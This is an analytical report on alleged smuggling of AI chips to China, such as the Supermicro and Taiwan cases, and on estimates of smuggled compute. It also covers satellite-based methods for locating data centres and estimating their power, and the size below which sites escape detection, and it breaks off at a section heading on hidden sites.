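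In the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors say that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, enough to fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. At 10 kW each, those servers would need 100 MW of IT power. Epoch thinks about half the chips were B200s, and servers with B200s draw more. To house the whole purchase, Company-1 would have needed one of the larger data centres in the world.

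A capacity check can fail if the evidence of capacity is forged. The defendants allegedly used false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers in rented warehouses. Supermicro's own auditors inspected one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

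Supermicro's sales records would have given the earliest warning, since they showed one customer's orders growing into the billions. Customs entries in Company-1's country should also have shown the servers arriving. US export statistics would have been less help, because they can list a server that stops in Taiwan on its way elsewhere as an export to Taiwan.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok company at the centre of Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers. If so, the buyer had a credible reason to order many servers. Quartz (2026) notes that US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies dealing with OBON or Supermicro and says its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips.

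Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that month that Liaw had pleaded not guilty, with a trial date of 2 November, and that Chang was still a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, but it pleaded guilty in 2006 over exports to Iran, and Fortune (2026) finds the mechanics of the two cases similar. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry has complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

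In a smaller case in Taiwan, a customs requirement did stop a shipment. Prosecutors there charged eight people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, a Taiwanese news report, describes allegations that the buyer declared it would install the servers in a rented room in Taiwan, though the room could not hold all 130 and the supposed lease was only a price quotation. Nvidia's inspectors visited in September 2025 and were satisfied, allegedly because an Nvidia manager had hidden the problem from them. Nvidia says it found no sign that its staff knew of any diversion. According to the allegations, in early 2026 the group sent 16 servers directly to China, 50 through Indonesia, and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong. When it tried to send the other 56 to Japan, Taiwanese customs asked for a strategic-goods permit, and the group's forged application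 exposed the scheme. A data-centre manager among the accused denies guilt and compares his company's role to a landlord's.

### Many small orders or a few large ones

Grunewald and Aird described two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale. One uses many shell companies in several countries, each placing small orders with Nvidia's distributors. The other uses a few cloud companies that order chips in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, rent out some as a genuine business, and send most to China.

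Under their central assumptions, the two patterns look very different in trade data. They assumed that a shell company would buy about 100 chips a year, or 12 to 13 servers worth about $3.3 million. A purchase that small would not stand out among a country's ordinary computer imports. The shell can pose as a biotech firm, a trading firm or almost any other business that might want a few servers. Gerut describes a Florida case in which the front was a fake property company, and prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China through Thailand and Malaysia.

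A cloud front would buy about 8,000 chips a year, in 1,000 servers that are worth roughly $266 million and need 10 MW of power. If the company sent 80% of them to China, the rest would need only 2 MW. Customs entries can therefore reveal a cloud front if the analyst also knows how much power the company uses. Grunewald and Aird suggest other signs, such as a lack of customers or of maintenance requests. The second may be weak, because one large buyer told them it had contacted Nvidia after its purchase only when it needed to replace broken chips.

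Import data can sometimes reveal that shell companies are linked. For example, thirty companies that together import 3,000 chips a year might share a director, an address or a freight forwarder. But finding the link takes company registers and shipment records that name the companies, and smugglers can replace a shell company cheaply. Distributors are better placed to notice because they see who is asking for the chips.

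Some purchases are too small for any import test to detect. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* instead examined contracts in China and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often one item in a large order covering many products and suppliers.

The Supermicro case fits the cloud-front pattern in that Company-1 placed large orders and bought directly from a server maker. According to Epoch AI's figures, it bought about 40,000 chips a year. That is five times what Grunewald and Aird expected of a typical front, but within the range they considered possible.

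### Lawful trade that looks suspicious

Nvidia's accounts are a common source of false alarms because they have reported sales by billing address. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, or more than $23 billion. According to Nvidia's annual report, customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. Anyone who compared the $23 billion with the capacity of Singapore's data centres would have found a large apparent surplus of chips, most of which were never shipped there. Delivery addresses are a better guide, though some are warehouses rather than data centres.

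Regional distribution hubs fail the capacity test for a similar reason. A distributor might import 2,000 servers without owning a data centre, then sell 1,200 in Malaysia and 800 in India. Its sales invoices should match customs entries in those two countries. Server factories also import large numbers of accelerators and export them inside finished machines.

Transit through a port can make two countries' trade statistics disagree without any fraud. Goods that change ships may wait in a bonded warehouse, which customs treats as outside the country, so the port country's import figures may omit a shipment that the exporting country recorded as going there. Smugglers like busy ports because inspectors are less likely to check any one shipment. Lawful traders also use these ports because more ships and flights serve them, so a route through Singapore is only slight evidence of diversion.

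A lawful re-export can look just like the final leg of a smuggling route. For example, a company that closes a site in Malaysia may sell its servers to a buyer in Japan. Trade totals do not show who the buyer is or whether the sale had a licence.

### Why most alerts will be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few importers divert chips. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies import AI servers and 20 of them (2%) divert chips. A test based on import records catches 80% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful importers.

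| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverters | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Lawful importers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All importers | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alerts, about a quarter, are correct. If 2 of the 1,000 companies were diverting chips, the same test would produce one or two correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

A second test, such as a check of the buyer's power supply, can improve these odds. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, about 13 diverters and 2 lawful companies will fail both. But the errors may well be related. A new cloud company that buys servers before its building is ready could easily fail both tests, and a smuggler with a forged lease might pass the second.

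Following up 65 alerts is a lot of work for the agency responsible. In 2023 the United States had one export control officer stationed in South-East Asia, according to Grunewald and Aird. Starting with the largest orders makes sense, since one cloud front can divert as many chips as dozens of shell companies.

### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch combined two methods, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale inside China, and did not derive the estimate from customs statistics.

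For the diversion method, Epoch added up alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of this total, so the estimate depends heavily on two sets of largely unproven allegations. Epoch reduced the total to account for false claims and for chips that may not have reached China, then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling.

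Epoch assumed that about 25% of diverted computing power is detected, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%). The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct measurement for chips. The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on this rate. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e, which at a 25% detection rate implies roughly 130,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The same detected amount would imply a total of about 1.3 million H100e if the detection rate were 10%, or about 165,000 if it were 80%.

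The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which multiply to about 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Its full model, which also covers 2025 and allows sales to vary between sellers, gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e.

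The two methods are not fully independent, since some of the chips on sale in China may also appear in the indictments. Epoch gave the diversion method more weight when it combined them, but the combined estimate is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging them pulls the median up.

CNAS had earlier estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's figures for all three, with 90% intervals in brackets.

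| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Starts from CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, total | Not covered | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, total | Not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

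Epoch's total is 23% above ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% above it in computing power. The gap is larger in computing power mainly because Epoch thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The broad agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale method on the CNAS approach. As a rougher check, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

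All three are far above what Grunewald and Aird expected in 2023. They thought a determined smuggling effort could move about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with an upper bound of 200,000. Epoch's central estimate for that year is 280,000, equivalent to 35,000 eight-chip servers worth more than $9 billion at the price used above. If most of them had passed through one small country, its import statistics should show a surge, but if they had been split evenly among ten countries, each would have imported about 290 extra servers a month, under a tariff code that also covers office computers.

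## Finding and measuring large data centres from outside

A buyer that imports more servers than its buildings can power has to explain where the rest went, but detecting the excess requires knowing how much power the buildings have. In the Supermicro case, the documents about power capacity were allegedly forged. For a large site, analysts can estimate the capacity independently from satellite images. They can count the cooling equipment outside a building, estimate how much heat it can remove, and infer the power available for the chips.

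### What stands outside the building

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A site with 100 MW of IT power has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat, as much as 50,000 household heaters of 2 kW each. In most designs that heat ends up in the surrounding air. The equipment that releases the heat needs a free flow of air, so it usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

Two other kinds of equipment, backup diesel generators and a substation, usually stand nearby. The generators need to be outdoors or well ventilated because of their exhaust. A large site needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of electricity from the grid. Factories may have a substation and hospitals have generators, so Epoch AI looks for all three kinds of equipment together.

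The table describes how these features look from above. It draws mainly on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

| Feature | Appearance from above | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, usually pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, but has lorries and loading bays along its edges |
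| Cooling towers | Clustered blocks with a few large round fans | Dry coolers can have fans of the same size but remove much less heat |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | The fans blur together unless the image is very sharp |
| Backup generators | Thin boxes in even rows beside the hall, without fans | They may supply much less than the site's full load |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be miles away |
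| Substation | Grey yard with transformers and thin steel frames | It may serve a neighbour, and in China or the Gulf it may be indoors |

Analysts pay most attention to the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that power is the first thing the team wants to know about a site and often what it knows least about. The team can estimate power from the cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate computing capacity and cost.

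### Finding candidate sites

Epoch usually starts with a written lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. The lead may give only the county. An analyst then searches that area in Google Earth or in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, looking for cleared land and large new buildings.

Epoch found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, this way after The New York Times reported that they existed. Epoch's analysts found a large patch of freshly cleared land in the county, zoomed in on the buildings, and saw that they matched an Amazon data centre the team had already identified in Indiana. If a visual search fails, the team uses AI tools to look for documents that give a more precise address. Epoch has also found sites by accident, coming across some belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking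 for part of a Meta campus in New Albany, Ohio.

Searching a whole country without leads is harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts it is feasible, because data halls can look too much like other industrial buildings. A recent Harvard study suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for the United States. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that the study used satellite images to build a list of 403 very large US data centres. But the list covers cloud computing of all kinds, and the researchers lacked the data to include every site. Someone looking for advanced chips would still have to work out which of the 403 hold any.

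### Dating the construction

Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, but each pixel covers a square of ground ten metres wide. A hall 300 metres long is 30 pixels across, so an analyst can see when the builders clear the land and when the roof goes on. A cooling fan five metres wide is smaller than one pixel, so the analyst cannot make it out.

An analyst needs commercial images to see the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists says this generally requires a resolution of 50 cm per pixel, and Epoch prefers 30 cm or better for counting the fans on each cooling unit. A new high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so it makes sense to use free images to follow a site and buy a sharp one when the roof is finished and the cooling equipment is likely to be arriving.

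Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a timeline for a Google site in Nebraska. Land clearing began in November 2021. Epoch counted the first building as operational in April 2024, six months after its roof was complete, because the equipment outside had by then looked finished for five months. The second building followed in November 2024 and the third, by Epoch's estimate, in June 2026. The third took about 20 months from foundation to operation, and Epoch uses that interval to forecast when a fourth will open.

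These dates also help check claims about old shipments. If a company says it installed servers in a particular hall in March, but images from June show the hall without a roof, the claim is false.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch has collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter, and the floor area of the unit. It uses separate models for cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Once the model has given the capacity of one unit, two formulas produce the power figures:

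- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for lights and power supplies, which add somewhat to the heat the computers produce. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information about the site.

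Suppose an analyst counts 60 chillers at a site run by a smaller company, and the model gives each a capacity of 2 MW, for a total cooling capacity of 120 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 140 MW of total facility power. The difference matters when comparing sources, since some companies announce IT power and others announce the total.

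At one building in Omaha, Epoch could check the first step against an official document. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states the capacity differently, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion uses the cooling-tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 4,396 watts:

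- 144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 gallons a minute per ton = 48,160 tons.
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = about 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is strong evidence that the model can estimate cooling capacity from a photograph, but not that it can estimate how much power the computers use. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so the building should have 175 to 210 MW of IT power at Google's assumed peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at the site.

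The site page does not explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for denser equipment that it plans to install later. The lower figure is probably deliberate, because Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* also works out at 79 MW per building for a site in Iowa whose newest building has seven towers. Applying the formula to the towers alone would give at least 525 MW for the three Omaha buildings, more than twice Epoch's total of 237 MW.

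### Checking the estimate against other records

A US data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Suppose it allows 60 generators of 3 MW each. If they cover the site's whole load, its total power is 180 MW, and its IT power is 150 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. If they cover only half the load, both figures are twice as high. Epoch finds that partial backup is increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

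Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the address, the planned number of buildings and the name of the facility's owner. They are the best public source on what a company intends to build, whereas an image shows only what it has built so far. However, companies change their plans, so an old permit may be out of date.

Companies and utilities also publish useful figures. If an operator discloses the number and type of its chips, Epoch multiplies the chip count by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. Epoch trusts this result more than the cooling estimate, but few operators disclose enough to calculate it.

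OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is unusually well documented. Epoch has six sources on its power, including the substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and a company report. Estimates of total facility power based on them still range from 139 to 190 MW per building, with the highest 37% above the lowest. Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### How large the errors are

Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. A site estimated at 80 MW could therefore exceed a 100 MW threshold.

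Part of the error arises because the same cooling tower removes more heat when operators run its fans faster. Product specifications suggest that actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exactly right, and in other cases the estimate was between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model to fit the reference data after initially finding larger errors.

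Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has large round fans like those on cooling towers. Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to them and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which it judged unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water, while a dry unit only blows air past sealed pipes, so it removes much less heat with a fan of the same size. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) wide. They are slightly larger than Google's fans in Omaha.

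Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was implausibly high. A fourfold error at a smaller site, such as estimating 200 MW instead of 50 MW, would be easier to miss.

Estimates of the site's future size have also changed. *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected 3.3 GW from four buildings, though Epoch warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. Microsoft then redesigned part of the site. In July 2026, Epoch projected 2.26 GW of IT power from 11 buildings.

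The cooling model does not work for standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, although one data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Analysts have to rely on generators, substations, permits and company statements instead. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as racks get denser, but existing buildings will be in use for years.

### Telling a finished building from a working one

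A data hall can look complete for months before its computers run, because the operator installs and tests the servers after the builders leave. The delay matters for export controls because a buyer who received thousands of servers last year, but whose only building has never been switched on, probably has them somewhere else.

Moving fans are one sign that a data centre is operating. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats two buildings as operational because many of their fans show these smears and cars are parked at the entrances. At Huawei's Horinger site in China, analysts also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers.

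A lack of cars can also suggest that a data centre is not yet operating. A building at Google's Council Bluffs site had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational until November, because construction was continuing and almost no cars were there. The presence of cars is weak evidence of operation by itself, since construction workers also drive to the site.

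Thermal images measure the heat more directly. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. According to the company, the image shows which chillers and transformers were active. SatVu sells such images, and its announcement included no electricity readings to check the claim against. Bitcoin machines and AI chips also both give off heat, so inspectors can't tell them apart from a thermal image.

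A drone can get closer. The data company SynMax flew one over Fairwater on 20 August 2026 (*Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04*, 2026). The cooling equipment for one hall was warm in some sections and cool in others, which SynMax interpreted as partial or rising load. A second hall gave no strong heat signal, although Microsoft had declared both operational. SynMax attributes the difference to the second hall's cooling units, which are mounted on the side and have no large surface to measure from above. A hall that looks cold may therefore still be running. The flight took place near midday, when sunlight warms roofs and concrete and makes hot equipment harder to distinguish.

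The dates for Fairwater's first facility show how long the final stage can take:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Satellite images | Construction looks complete |
| 16 April | Microsoft post, used by Epoch AI | Operational |
| 23 June | Microsoft announcement | Fully operational |
| 20 August | SynMax drone flight | One hall under partial load |

SynMax and Epoch also disagree about the facility's size. SynMax lists 114 MW for the two halls, less than a third of Epoch's 369 MW. The figures may measure different things, but anyone comparing Fairwater's capacity with its chip deliveries would get very different results depending on which figure they used.

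Even established data centres normally run below full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use, and a thermal image gives a rough idea of how much it was using when the image was taken.

### Where images and official accounts disagreed

Companies have reasons to announce progress early, and the Federation of American Scientists found an example at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so that claim was accurate.

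On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the building would stand, without a full foundation. The Federation concludes that the builders could not have finished the steel by the time of the announcement. Later images show metal framing that was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original schedule was also wrong. It had promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

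A supplier checking whether a customer has room for an order could easily rely on a press release like Khazna's. The announced 100 MW would justify an order of about 80,000 H100s, but in April 2025 the site could not have powered any of them. Nothing suggests that Khazna misled a chip supplier, but someone diverting chips could use the same kind of announcement as cover.

Another tracking company, Cleanview, found a larger discrepancy in April 2026. Fermi America said on its website that the first stage of construction at its Project Matador data centre was complete, but satellite images showed no buildings above ground and no progress from month to month.

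The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. The site's opponents had arranged the flight, though a sharp satellite image could have shown the same thing. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received a permit for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

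The Federation also used Colossus to test how well substations indicate power. The local utility had published an annotated image that labelled one substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. A third substation in later images was about as large as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans. It was supplying 150 MW from the first two substations and building another to provide a further 150 MW.

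Estimates based on cooling were much less precise. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation cites Epoch estimates from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The range includes the true figure but is wide enough to include many others. The Federation's author had helped annotate Epoch's satellite images, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's methods.

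### How much the public lists cover

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because Epoch has to estimate the world total from chip sales. The known sites have about 15 GW of IT power. If the missing sites deliver as much computing per megawatt, they have about 18 GW in total, and the 90% interval corresponds to a range of 4 to 35 GW.

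The 46% figure is worldwide, and coverage is probably much better in the United States than elsewhere. Many US local governments put permits online, where analysts can search them for an address. Where permits are secret or hard to obtain, analysts lack one of the main ways to locate a site.

Even after finding such a site, analysts have no generator list to compare with their cooling estimate and no site plan to show how many buildings will follow, so mistakes like the one at Fairwater are harder to correct. Some official information does appear in more secretive countries, such as a Chinese local government's notice about a completed building at Horinger, but analysts cannot count on it. In cloudy regions, a satellite may also pass many times before it gets a clear view.

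Epoch also deliberately leaves most data centres that opened before 2024 off its list, and it adds a planned one only after construction has begun and completion looks likely. An older building refitted with new AI servers could therefore be missing even if its location is well known.

### What images do not show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data centre holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's cooling model has since weakened the objection about power, but the objection about chip types still applies.

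Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's campus in Wuhu, China, depends heavily on which chips it assumes are there. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch cut the estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had previously credited the site with about 101,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and now assumed a mixture that included nearly 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s. For someone enforcing US export controls, the main question is whether a building holds tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, but its cooling equipment would look the same either way.

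Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, may show floor markings where the rows of racks will stand. An analyst could use these to estimate how many racks will fit, but they give no information about the chips inside.

An image also cannot identify the owner of the chips, who may be neither the landlord nor the operator of the building. On 30 October Epoch changed the listed chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, in northern China, from the data centre company VNET to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and marked the new entry as speculative. If the chips in such a building were subject to export controls, investigators would need to know which company had bought them.

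Companies other than the owner can also use the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI, as the owner of the chips, but lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users alongside it. The fans, generators and substation outside stay the same when the users change.

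## How small or well hidden a data centre can be before it is missed

A campus that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to overlook, but 1,000 H100s fit in a building as ordinary as a supermarket. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined what an outside observer could distinguish at four sizes, from 100,000 H100e down to 100. They conclude that detection is mostly reliable down to about 10,000 H100e if the owner does not try to hide the site. If the owner does try, they say, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

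### What each size looks like from outside

Cooling equipment is again the main clue. The power figures here follow Koopmanschap and Barten's rough rule of 1 kW per H100e.

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Ordinary sites that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Bitcoin mines and heavy industry, in electricity records |
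| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Factories and large hospital campuses, in electricity records |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Nearly half of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e is large enough to need them, yet its computers take up only about 2,000 square metres. US statistics suggest that cooling towers are unusual at small buildings. Only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. But 3% is still 30,000 of every million buildings, so the type of tower matters too. Data centres of this size have tall arrays on the ground, whereas many commercial buildings have small units on the roof.

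For a site with 1,000 H100e, designers usually choose air-cooled chillers, long boxes that can each remove roughly 1 MW of heat. One or two of these on a hotel roof would not attract attention. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten rate three ways of detecting a site whose owner is not hiding it:

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | Access needed |
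|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | None |
| Aircraft | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Permission to fly over |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | The utility's cooperation |

Aircraft are slightly better than satellites at detecting data centres because their cameras can show details centimetres across and view a building from the side. They might also pick out the fences, vehicle barriers and guarded entrances that Pilz and Heim list as normal security for a data centre, though warehouses with valuable stock have these too. But a government that wants to hide a site can refuse permission to fly.

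Two US sites show what analysts can see when a data centre is not hidden. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a Virginia site with 88,000 H100e and 82 MW of IT power, where coloured streaks from the cooling-tower fans showed that one building was running. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a much smaller site, with 20,000 H100e and 16 MW, where Epoch could count 17 cooling units on the roof of a building still under construction. However, Epoch usually starts from a written lead, so these cases are better evidence that it can confirm sites of this size than that it can find them by searching.

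### The test behind the 10 MW limit

The 10 MW limit is based on the economics of cooling towers and a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

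Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might have recognised a 4 MW site, which could hold about 3,200 H100s.

The result for larger sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were only ten, a program that normally misses one site in five would still find them all about one time in ten. A perfect score on a hundred sites would be much stronger evidence.

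The detection rate also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to check. The sample could include only data centres that somebody already knew about, so it is poor evidence of how well the program finds hidden ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number comes from a single piece of open research. They add that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Their number is best read as a size at which public methods have worked, and the smallest detectable size is still unknown.

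### Newer chips fit in smaller sites

Satellites detect equipment that removes heat, so their limit depends on power, and newer chips fit more computing capacity under it.

An H100 chip has a design power of 700 watts, according to Pilz and Heim, but the rest of the server raises the total to about 1.25 kW per chip. For the B200, it is reasonable to assume about 14 kW per eight-chip server. The power needed for 10,000 H100e is then:

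- **With H100s:** 10,000 chips ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers; 1,250 × 10 kW = 12.5 MW.
- **With B200s:** 10,000 ÷ 2.3 = about 4,350 chips, or 544 servers; 544 × 14 kW = about 7.6 MW.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which implies about 13 MW for 10,000. A data centre with that computing capacity would therefore be above the 10 MW limit if it used H100s, but below it if it used B200s. Epoch's figures for Lake Mariner work out at 8 MW per 10,000 H100e, close to the B200 result.

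Google's own chips could reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing much further. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power today, and projects that it will have 904,000 H100e and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for 10,000 H100e would then fall from about 11.9 MW to 4.4 MW. A site just under 10 MW could hold 8,000 H100e with H100 servers, 13,000 with B200s and nearly 23,000 at Omaha's projected efficiency.

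Scher and Thiergart cite growth in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips five years newer than the H100 would need only about 1.2 MW to provide 10,000 H100e, and one or two chillers of the size used in hotels could cool them. The B200 calculation suggests slower progress, about 1.6 times over roughly two years. Even at this slower rate, a limit that is adequate now will soon be inadequate.

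Better algorithms also reduce the size of the data centre needed to reach a given capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that if a few scattered university-sized clusters could train a dangerous model, neither the United States nor China could verify that the other was complying with a proposed agreement between them.

### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

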